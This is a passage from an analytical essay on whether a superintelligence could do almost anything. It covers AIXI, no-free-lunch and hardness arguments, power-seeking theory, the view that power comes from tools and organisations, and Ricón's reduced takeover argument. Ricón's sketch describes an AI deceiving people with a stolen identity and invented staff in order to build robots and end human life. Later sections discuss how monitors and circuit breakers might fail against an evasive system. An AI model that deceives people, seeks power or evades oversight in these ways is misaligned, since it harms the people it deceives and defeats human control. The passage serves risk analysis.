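Conclusions about AIXI apply best to real systems when they concern what it cannot do. If the optimal agent can do no better than guess the next toss of a fair coin, neither can anything else. An agent is optimal if no other way of acting has a better expected result, but that result may still be poor. If no treatment could cure a certain disease, an optimal agent could not cure it. So even a proof that a machine was optimal would not show that it could do almost anything.

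Conclusions about what AIXI would achieve are harder to transfer to real systems. Unlike AIXI, a real system has to use computing power to examine each option. AIXI is also not part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable programs and is not computable itself, so it cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of its environment. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory addresses both problems. The original theory, however, does not cover agents that protect their own hardware or compete with equals, both of which are common in takeover stories.

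The same report does give a reason to expect real systems to move towards the ideal. Training a large model to predict text can be viewed as approximating, with limited resources, the universal prediction at AIXI's core. Adding planning would, in principle, bring the model closer to a general agent. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. The theory thus indicates how systems could improve, but not how much they would improve with a given amount of computing power.

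They define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This is a higher bar than outdoing the best individuals, but they still place it below AIXI, the theoretical optimal agent, and call such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list limits from physics, logic, imperfect measurement and the time it takes to build things, but concede that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

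One result about optimal agents does not depend on optimality. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. A later chapter of the thesis extends this to a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be directed at different goals by adjusting their parameters. This supports Bostrom's expectation that machines with different goals would seek similar resources. However, the result concerns what a system would tend to try, and a bounded agent that tries to gain power may still fail.

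### No free lunch

A theorem published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997 seems to rule out a general problem-solver. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* includes it among three results that constrain any AI system, whatever its design, data or size.

The theorem concerns a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A "problem" is any assignment of scores to candidates. A search method tries candidates one at a time, may use the scores so far to decide what to try next, and never tries the same candidate twice. If every possible problem is equally likely, then any two search methods have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores after the same number of trials. So neither method finds good solutions faster on average.

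A search of three boxes shows how a cleverer search order can gain nothing. Each box, A, B or C, either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens A and then B. Another opens C first, then A if C held a prize or B if it didn't. The first searcher finds at least one prize in the four arrangements where A holds a prize and the two where A is empty but B isn't, for a total of six. The second finds at least one in the four where C holds a prize and the two where C is empty but B isn't, which is also six.

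The usual reply is that real-world problems are not drawn at random from all possible problems. Suppose we learn that A and B always have the same contents. Only four arrangements remain, and the first searcher succeeds in two of them and the second in three. The second does better because its method happens to exploit a regularity in the world. Problems without regularities dominate the theorem's average. If we write the contents of a thousand boxes as a string of a thousand bits, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. AIXI's weighting instead assumes that simpler worlds are likelier, and under that assumption some agents do better than others.

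The reply is convincing. Without it, the theorem would also imply that engineers are no better than blind chance at designing bridges. But the theorem still places a condition on any claim of general ability. A superintelligence can outperform people only on tasks with regularities that it knows or can learn. A truly random password has no regularities, so the cleverest guesser is no better at finding it than any other guesser that works at the same speed.

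### Computational hardness

A stronger version of the objection grants that the world has structure but argues that its important problems are still too hard. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has a short proof that can be checked quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved this by late 2026.

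If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time, so a superintelligence couldn't either. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, however, this has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people, because such results mainly concern exact and fully general methods.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Yet people solve large cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. A better route would therefore save less than 0.01 per cent, so Helsgaun's already offered almost all of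 the practical value. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument from hardness to attack it. The argument holds that most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, and that an agent can solve hard problems only when they are small. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain only slightly greater rewards, which will make little difference in the long run. Branwen finds versions of this argument in the writing of the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. Naam argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies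 that the machine could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor.

Branwen disputes nearly every step of the chain. Agents rarely need exact answers to the worst cases, and by 2007 somebody had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible length. An agent can also change the problem. Spies, for example, seldom break a strong cipher by solving the mathematics behind it, since they can steal the key or tamper with the computer before it reaches its buyer. Two agents that face the same hard problem may differ enormously in speed and resources, and a slight edge over a rival can have large consequences. In 2016 the leading chess engine's rating implied an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Branwen calculates that the engine would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, but this calculation ignores draws because it treats the expected score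 as the chance of winning a game.

Turner illustrates the point about rivals with the example of 1940, when it seemed possible that Hitler would win. Nobody would have found it reassuring that he would need to solve NP-hard problems to arrange supply lines to North America, because armies make do with workable routes and every other army faces the same hard problems.

Approximation helps most where a near miss still has value, as with a delivery route that is 0.05% too long, but some scientific problems may be more like guessing a password, where one wrong character makes the answer useless. One critic of Branwen's essay, who studies complexity theory and posts as lazygraduatestudent, accepts the standard caveats but holds that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that no AI may ever be able to predict chaotic systems very well. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion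 *Complexity no bar to AI*, defends complexity as a decent rule of thumb, especially the complexity of finding approximate answers in the average case. Both seem right that hardness is evidence about particular tasks. Neither treats it as a general limit on intelligence, and lazygraduatestudent adds that such limits would not stop an AI from killing everyone.

The argument still has supporters. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that fears about AI rest on an undefined notion of intelligence, and proposes computational hardness as a sturdier foundation. Intelligence does have a technical definition, the Legg–Hutter score, but nobody can compute it. The score is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it.

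Events in late 2026 showed that claims about how hard a problem is to compute rest partly on conjecture. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the work needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis and that the two researchers who proposed it were helping to organise an independent review. The practical effect seems small so far. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that both algorithms are purely theoretical and that Anthropic's paper disclaims any bearing on solving such puzzles in practice. Eurasia Review adds that the claims leave P versus NP open.

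In November the same companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, meaning that certain calculations are easy to define but have no efficient method. If all these results hold up, they remove one supposed barrier and strengthen the case for another.

### Tending towards an outcome

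A system can also fall short of the ideal by pursuing its goal less thoroughly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. For many such measures, a maximiser has a reason to control everything that gives it any leverage. But exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so Grace concludes that everything with goals in the physical world is at best a "pseudo-agent", which tends to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so.

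Systems differ in how far they go to achieve a goal. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a better one might also open and close the windows. A system much further along this scale would keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding the house, paying for research and founding a mining empire. Grace argues that many useful systems could stay near the modest end, and calls them weak pseudo-agents. For example, a household robot could run on a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably, but it would have no process that searches for strange new ways to do so.

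This matters for ability because fast-takeoff stories assume that a blocked machine will search for another way and find one. A weak pseudo-agent could be superhuman at every task it had learned and still stop when its usual methods failed. Grace imagines AI systems that make Walmart more profitable by forecasting and planning much as a good executive would, without considering nanotechnology.

Defenders answer that there is pressure to move along the scale, because an inconsistent system loses out by its own standards and so has some reason to make itself more consistent. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always leads to a sensible maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences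 are still circular. Grace also thinks that buyers would want some goal-directedness, since it saves them from planning everything themselves, but might avoid systems whose methods they couldn't foresee.

These are guesses about design and demand, and the household robot is a favourable example. A fixed list of reactions may be enough for tidying, but it is hard to see how a system could run a research programme with such a list. The more open-ended the task, the more a system must search for methods its makers did not anticipate, and the less suited Grace's modest machine is to it.

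In a related criticism, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the theory of power-seeking AI wrongly assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it cleanly. He said Anthropic's research had found them to be far more psychologically complex. He also thought that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out to be wrong.

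According to a rebuttal on LessWrong, evidence from present models is irrelevant because those models are not very powerful. On this view, the value of acquiring power is a fact about competitive settings, which one can observe in markets, biology and computer security without studying AI. A system that developed no tendency to seek power would be too weak for what people want from it, and even if somebody built a strong system without that tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one with it.

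Another participant gave the example of a programming system trained to write code. It might fully understand that taking over the world would raise the chance of finishing the program, and still think only about the code. Both sides could cite human behavior as evidence. Landing on the Moon took deliberate reasoning from ends to means, while experts in established fields often see the right move without it. The participant who wrote the rebuttal answered that one should look at harsh competitions with few restrictions, where the best strategies win.

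The claim that a system that doesn't seek power would be too weak to be useful seems to me overstated for many tasks. A superhuman programmer could be useful without acquiring power or resources. The claim is more plausible for conflicts, where a side that passes up effective opportunities tends to lose to one that takes them.

### From an apple pie to the universe

In an essay, the writer Jason Crawford questions the step these stories take from a modest request to unlimited means. He sums up the theory in a joke adapted from Carl Sagan: to make an apple pie, you must first become dictator of the universe. Crawford grants that a machine can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed, but it doesn't follow that every plan for fetching coffee must include armed protection for the machine.

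Crawford thinks that only extreme pressure to optimise would produce such plans, and that the usual examples assume such pressure. In Bostrom's example, a machine that must make exactly 32 paperclips keeps testing them forever because each test makes success slightly more certain. In Arbital's, a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed uses up another star's mass and energy to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Nobody would have a commercial reason to build either machine. If a pie is worth $20, raising the chance of getting it from 99% to 99.9% is worth 18 cents, so a sensible pie-maker would refuse any precaution that cost more.

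An optimal agent such as AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it would examine every precaution, however tiny the gain. A bounded agent has to spend time and computing power on the search, and at some point looking for a better plan isn't worthwhile. As computing becomes cheaper, the agent can search for longer before reaching that point.

The best reply to Crawford is that somebody has to build the costs into the goal. If the goal includes only the pie, the 18 cents is pure gain and any expense is justified. One commenter compared this to students who check their exam answers a sixth time because they have nothing else to do with the remaining minutes. Even if the goal includes costs, a machine that may earn money without penalty can pay for its precautions and keep expanding. People also set goals with no natural end, such as maximum profit. A further worry, described on Arbital, is that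 a machine that optimises only mildly might delegate the work to one that doesn't.

Crawford seems right that an extreme plan does not follow from the request alone. The goal must also have no limit and ignore downsides, and the overnight paperclip request meets the first condition because it asks for "as many as possible". But the essay is mainly about what a machine would attempt, and a machine willing to use unlimited means might not have them.

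### Is being better than humans enough?

Defenders answer most of these objections by arguing that a machine doesn't have to be optimal, because its opponents aren't either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity. They would need only to be smarter than people and to have better rules of thumb than evolution gave us.

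The reply that a system only has to beat its opponents is strong when the task is a contest. Perfect play on a full Go board is far beyond any computer, yet programs beat the best humans. Hacking against defenders, trading against other traders and outmanoeuvring a government are also contests. The takeovers in AI 2027 and in the book by Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't require an optimal agent, and the no-free-lunch theorems and NP-hardness give little reason to dismiss them.

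The size of the advantage still matters, and so does the number of chances to recover. Branwen's match calculation favours the stronger player because a lost game can be made up in the next one. A secret plan may not allow that kind of recovery. If a machine has a 94% chance of succeeding at each of twenty steps, and a single failure exposes it, it completes all twenty only 29% of the time. This calculation weakens scenarios that need a long unbroken run of successes much more than scenarios in which the machine can retreat and try again. As with Bostrom's superpowers, the machine's opponent is the rest of civilisation rather than any one person.

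The reply, like the comparison with Kasparov, helps much less with wishes that are not contests. Grace adds that even in a zero-sum contest, a machine can beat people without gaining more from the situation than people ever did.

When the obstacle is nature, a better optimiser will still do better if imperfect solutions are useful, as with delivery routes or partly effective drugs. But outperforming people isn't enough for other feats in the stories, such as designing molecular machines that work the first time, forecasting chaotic systems far ahead, finding words that would persuade almost anyone, and turning a request into unlimited paperclips by morning. These require close to the best possible performance, and some may be impossible even then.

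A machine that had won its conflict with people could be far from optimal at everything else and might still achieve some of the grander feats, because it could spend decades on them. But it would first have to win that conflict by much more ordinary means.

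## The objection that power comes from tools and organisations more than from single minds

Some critics think that people owe most of their power to tools and organisations, and rather little to their individual brains. If so, a machine with a much better mind would gain less power than fast-takeoff stories assume. If it had to beat people by ordinary means, its opponents would have computers, laboratories, companies and armies, and by then AI systems of their own.

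### From intelligence to power

The best-known recent version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so they focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think power determines what AI will do to the world. A person's power often doesn't match their intelligence. For example, a dull heir to a large company can change much more than a brilliant prisoner can.

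People today can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors could not, although the two differ little in biology. Knowledge, tools and technology made the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that modern humans are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and that they became so without better brains.

AI is another of these tools, so people who use it become more capable as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think comparing a future AI with an unaided person is misleading. They compare it with people who also use AI, and see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which the AI would surpass these people. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a machine's speed decides the result, but expect few among real-world tasks, and predict that forecasting elections will not be one. Where a job needs superhuman speed,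 as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole system.

Tools also need organisations that know how to use them. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. Large gains came only after they rearranged whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. This was nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

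The distinction between intelligence and power also affects where people can intervene. The usual fear is that an AI's growing capability gives it more power, which leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capability from turning into power, for example by giving each system access only to what its job requires. Writers who fear superintelligence mostly expect such limits to fail, so they concentrate on giving the machine the right goals.

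The historical step does not fully support the essay's conclusion. It shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, so better brains are not necessary for more power. But history contains no period in which brains improved much, so we cannot infer from it how much power better brains would add. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 about economic history in general, in which human brains stayed roughly the same throughout. Tools also need a mind that can use them. A chimpanzee with free access to a university library would be no more powerful than before, and there may be tools that we are equally unable to use.

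Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, raised a related objection. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think that evolution reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said that Alexander had assumed that biology sets the level of human ability, which they reject. They pointed out that nobody expects a time traveller from the savannah to predict elections. People do it with polls, training and software, all of which can improve, and AI research may improve them further.

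That reply deals with the objection as Alexander put it, but leaves open whether a brain with a fixed speed and a small working memory can make full use of every tool that people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most tasks are not like chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a decisive advantage. They think that in forecasting in particular, a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as well as is possible. Whether this holds depends on the structure of the task, so it has to be checked for each one.

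### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

By 2026 AI systems had improved a great deal, but Narayanan and Kapoor kept the core of their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that July, Narayanan (2026) again argued that learning and tools, not biology, limit human performance at most tasks. In October he made his case on the podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode the show titled "Intelligence Isn't Power".

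The 2025 essay treats it as a fact about human abilities that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI. In the keynote transcript published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan instead describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and says "I think we can ensure" that people win it. He calls the result he hopes for "co-superintelligence", but allows that it may become impossible in some distant future. He also says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, whatever the systems' goals, and that preventing it will take politics and hard work.

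This makes the argument more plausible, but it shifts the limit on AI systems' power from what they can do to what people permit. If people need laws to stop AI systems from running companies, then the systems might be able to run them. Anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could get round human permission will not find that limit reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also given more attention to recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay mentions it briefly and expects automation to increase gradually. The September 2025 guide says that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the system, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November that will, among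 other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise the belief that bottlenecks don't matter because superintelligence is all-powerful, but they now also criticise people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, Kapoor and his colleagues want to know whether trials could be faster. On this view, people might choose to remove some of the obstacles to power.

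### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, offers a different reason to doubt that better minds would bring much more power. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) aims to define intelligence so that machines and people can be compared. As ARC Prize summarises the definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. A program that needs a million games to learn what a child learns in ten may end up the better player, but by this definition it is less intelligent than the child.

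In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet argued that people wrongly imagine intelligence as a quantity without limit, like height, and so suppose that a future machine might have an IQ of 10,000. He calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his view, raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller, because once a ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts at length in his newsletter, Noahpinion.

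A guessing game shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose a hidden rule is equally likely to be any of 1,024 candidates, and a learner can ask only yes-or-no questions. The best question rules out half of the remaining candidates, so even an ideal learner needs ten questions. Someone who tries the candidates one at a time needs about five hundred on average, so greater intelligence could cut the number about fiftyfold. Once they need only twelve, no further gain in intelligence could save them more than two questions.

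Chollet's argument therefore depends on how close people already are to the upper bound on intelligence. He concedes that even smart individuals fall short of it. He also grants machines some advantages besides intelligence, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says that people can get most of these from external tools. A notebook, for example, makes up for imperfect memory, and a computer makes up for slow arithmetic.

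Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person on where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose lunch much better than a thoughtful human, because the available facts don't contain a better answer.

A limit on how efficiently a system learns does not by itself limit how much it can learn. A power station can never be more than 100% efficient at converting fuel into electricity, and the best stations are already well on the way. Their owners can still produce ten times as much electricity by building nine more. Similarly, a machine no better than a person at learning from each example could learn far more by taking in a million times as many. Chollet's argument counts against the idea of a single mind as far beyond us as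 we are beyond dogs, but it has less force against a machine that surpasses us through speed and numbers, unless external tools do close those gaps.

Tools seem to make up for people's limited memory better than for their limited speed. A notebook stores facts well, but somebody still has to read it, and a person can hold only a few of those facts in mind at once. A system that could hold the whole notebook in mind might notice a connection between pages 12 and 900 that the owner would never see.

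### Growth that comes from a whole economy

Robin Hanson made a related argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that improved itself, outpaced everyone else and took over the world. Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from a vast number of innovations, most of them small, made by different people and spread by trade and imitation. A better steam valve helps its inventor, but competitors have it too within a few years.

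On this view, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, and a mind that is good at them contains a great deal of accumulated detail, so no single clever redesign would improve them all. Hanson also warned against imagining small self-sufficient systems, such as space colonies, tiny factories or machines in a basement. Modern production is powerful because millions of specialists rely on one another, and a project cut off from them would lose most of its power.

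Hanson accepted that change could be fast, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would gain. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and he thought another shift might cut the doubling time to months or even weeks. He expected a fast-growing economy of many competing machines and owners, and thought it very unlikely that one machine would outgrow all the others combined.

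The writer Magnus Vinding makes a similar case in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence", the mental abilities that tests measure and the ability to achieve goals in general. Mental ability contributes to achieving goals, but so do hands, language, machines and institutions. Nobody, however clever, could build a modern computer alone, because it takes miners, chemists, toolmakers and power stations all over the world. So an enormous gain in a machine's mental abilities would not bring an equal gain in what it could achieve. Vinding sees civilisation as a whole as the system that improves itself.

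Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's history, like that in *AI as Normal Technology*, could not show what happens when the minds themselves change. He also doubted that competitors could copy an AI's advances as easily as they could copy a steam valve, since two systems with different designs might have no parts in common. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Within days it had surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries, using a fairly simple design and no human games. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and offers little evidence about how much detail a general mind needs.

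Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Large language models acquired a wide range of skills from one general training method, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than one in which separate parts accumulate slowly. But the method spread quickly and several companies stayed close together, which so far is closer to the world Hanson described. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, announced their claimed disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis on the same day. One company might still pull ahead if AI systems took over most of the research.

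A machine also does not need to rebuild the economy to use it. Like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, it could get what it needs from unwitting people, much as any company buys steel without owning a mine. Vinding's point still matters, because a machine that depends on suppliers can lose them. Until it has robots to replace them, it has to keep millions of people working without letting them find out what they are working for.

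### Copies that use the same tools

If people owe their power to tools and organisations, an AI might acquire it the same way. A system that can write software can also use a spreadsheet, a search engine or a laboratory's ordering page, usually faster than a person can. Its copies can divide the work as a company's employees do, so the AI side of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison may be an organisation too.

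A million copies of one AI system may accomplish less than a million people. A person or program has to divide the task, pass on the results and catch the mistakes. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses one flaw in ten, three who err independently will all miss the same flaw only once in a thousand times, but three copies that overlook the same flaws will still miss one in ten. People with different backgrounds have an advantage here, although a company could get some of it by using several different AI systems.

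Smith (2026) takes Chollet's argument seriously but still expects AI to change the world. He thinks machines smarter than people have in effect arrived, citing an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. Yet employment has hardly changed, and productivity growth is unremarkable. He accepts that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns, and that machines may therefore never be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But he thinks AI could bring huge gains because it combines human-style intelligence with the things computers have always done well.

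One of these things is copying. The birth rate limits the supply of human minds, and nobody knows how to raise it by much. Data centres are ordinary physical capital, so a society can use part of its output to build more and get more mental work done each year. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in the middle of any city. He does not expect output to become infinite, and in a reply to a reader of Noahpinion he appears to agree that the stock of machines would eventually level off, leaving each person with far more capital to work with. He calls the process another industrial revolution and says it would hardly matter whether a machine could beat a person in a direct contest of intelligence.

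His other main argument concerns patterns too complex for people to grasp. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human language, with frustrating results. Language models then learned to write fluently, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that much else in the world follows patterns too complicated for a textbook but too regular to count as chaos. He calls these patterns "cloud laws", and economies, hot plasmas and turbulent air might follow them. He also expects AI to help companies capture tacit knowledge, which is what employees know how to do but have never written down.

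Smith says that if cloud laws are common, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with ordinary computing tools can come close to what AI achieves in science. In a research team, one person has to understand a whole pattern before they can explain it to another. A thousand scientists can divide up a problem that has separable parts, but not one whose solution depends on ten thousand weak influences acting together, because none of them ever sees the pattern.

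But language is a favourable example. People had already produced a huge amount of text, at no cost to the companies that collected it, and language was certain to be learnable because human brains produce and understand it every day. Nobody has a comparable record of plasmas or recessions. The same reader objected that engineers already control many systems without applying the underlying laws, using simple controllers that measure how far a machine has drifted from its target and push it back, as cruise control does in a car. The reader also thought AI had so far added only marginal benefits, even in fusion reactors. Cloud laws may well exist outside language, but their number and value are open questions.

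In Smith's account, the copies work for people and the gains build up as companies invest, so his argument does not support the kind of superintelligence found in fast-takeoff stories. But if a million copies could transform an economy for their owners, they might also be formidable if they worked for themselves, even if there were a limit to how intelligent each copy could be.

### When the human adds little

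Chess has already passed through a period when people and machines played better together than either did alone. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, apparently because they were better at deciding which machine to trust and when. As the engines improved, people contributed less. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. A critical reply to their essay, *ai is not normal technology*, uses the history of chess as a parallel for how their argument may hold up over time.

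If a person can always copy the AI's answer, a team of the two should never do worse than the AI alone. The claim that AI cannot outperform people who use AI is therefore almost trivial, since it would be true even if the people contributed nothing. The important measure is how much better the team performs than the AI alone, and in chess that difference is close to zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested short decisions, so they are little guide to running a company with a modern system, but they show that people don't automatically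 benefit from a better tool. The comparison also holds only if the AI is on the user's side. A person who defers to an AI that is working against them would be better off without it.

Narayanan gives evidence that people still contribute a good deal. In his keynote, he reported tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and noticing one's own errors, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, in which case somebody has to check everything. He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the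 coding instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the engineer would finish projects one and a half times as fast. This evidence does not rule out AI learning to do the rest as well.

People might also keep control after they stop contributing any skill. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who lift nothing but decide where the load goes. Similarly, a taxi passenger who can't drive still chooses the destination. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't strictly need to show that people will keep improving the machine's performance. They could instead show that people can supervise a much more capable system without losing too much of its advantage.

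Supervision slows an AI down, however. If an AI makes a decision every second and a person needs a minute to review each one, full review makes the team sixty times slower than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that when a person must approve every action, either the person starts approving without checking or the team loses to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring and circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit. These cause much less delay, but it is harder to know whether they would hold against a system trying to get past them than whether they work on ordinary software. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although war is where slowing down to supervise machines might do a side the most harm.

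Defenders of fast-takeoff stories have to show that the human contribution will shrink in research, strategy and negotiation as it did in chess, where the rules are fixed and a program can play millions of practice games. They also have to explain how a machine acting alone would get the money, equipment and legal authority that people now control. The chess example doesn't show how, since engines have been far better than every grandmaster for about twenty years and have gained no power from it.

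## The view that AI can be dangerous without being nearly all-powerful

Some writers accept many of the objections to the idea that a superintelligence could do almost anything, but still expect advanced AI to be dangerous. They think a machine could do enormous harm with roughly the abilities people already have, if it worked much faster, ran as a huge number of copies, or did most of the world's work. If they are right, showing that AI could not become nearly all-powerful does little to show that it is safe.

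### Ricón's reduced argument

Writers who explain how an AI takeover would succeed often rely on self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement, or the power to talk anyone into anything. José Luis Ricón suspects that these may run into physical limits. In *Set Sail For Fail?* he therefore gives them up for the sake of argument and assumes the following:

- Nanotechnology can do nothing beyond what living cells already do.
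- No undiscovered science would greatly empower the machine, so its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers.
- The machine can't manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist.
- There is no recursive self-improvement. The machine can improve itself a little and use more hardware, but the first version is already close to the best possible.

Ricón asks readers to imagine a system that can do any mental task that some living person can do, but a hundred times faster. It knows all public data, forgets nothing, and can make plans too complex for people to work out in a reasonable time. He also assumes that safety research has failed and that somebody has given the system the goal of making the earth uninhabitable, so he can set motive aside and ask only whether the system could succeed.

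Ricón's main argument is a comparison with Google. A large company wastes much of its effort because each employee knows only a small part of the business. People have to hold meetings, hire managers and train replacements for colleagues who leave. He then imagines that everyone at Google could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked, and think a hundred times faster. Ricón believes that this "Google Borg" could threaten human survival, given enough time, and that a group of cooperating AI copies would be much like it.

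One of his sketches shows how such a system might begin with ordinary fraud. It founds a company under a stolen identity, posing as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It hires an assistant, who never meets the founder, to do whatever requires a human presence. It also posts in the staff chat as invented colleagues, so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots are good enough, they run the factory and the system no longer needs the staff.

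Ricón concedes less than he appears to. If a company of 100,000 people thought a hundred times faster, it would do ten million person-years of mental work each year, which is not far below the raw labour of the AI systems in AI 2027. He also defines the machine as having a far more accurate picture of the world than any human has, at least in the areas that matter for competing over resources, which comes close to assuming that it would win the competition.

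Ricón doubts that any system could predict events very far ahead. He rejects a story in which a machine starts a civil war in Brazil through a long chain of trivial events, because he thinks no realistic amount of computing could predict the chain. The machine's advantage in planning would therefore have to come mostly from making many ordinary plans quickly and replacing those that failed. Such planning is more plausible than perfect foresight, but each failed plan gives people a chance to notice what the machine is doing.

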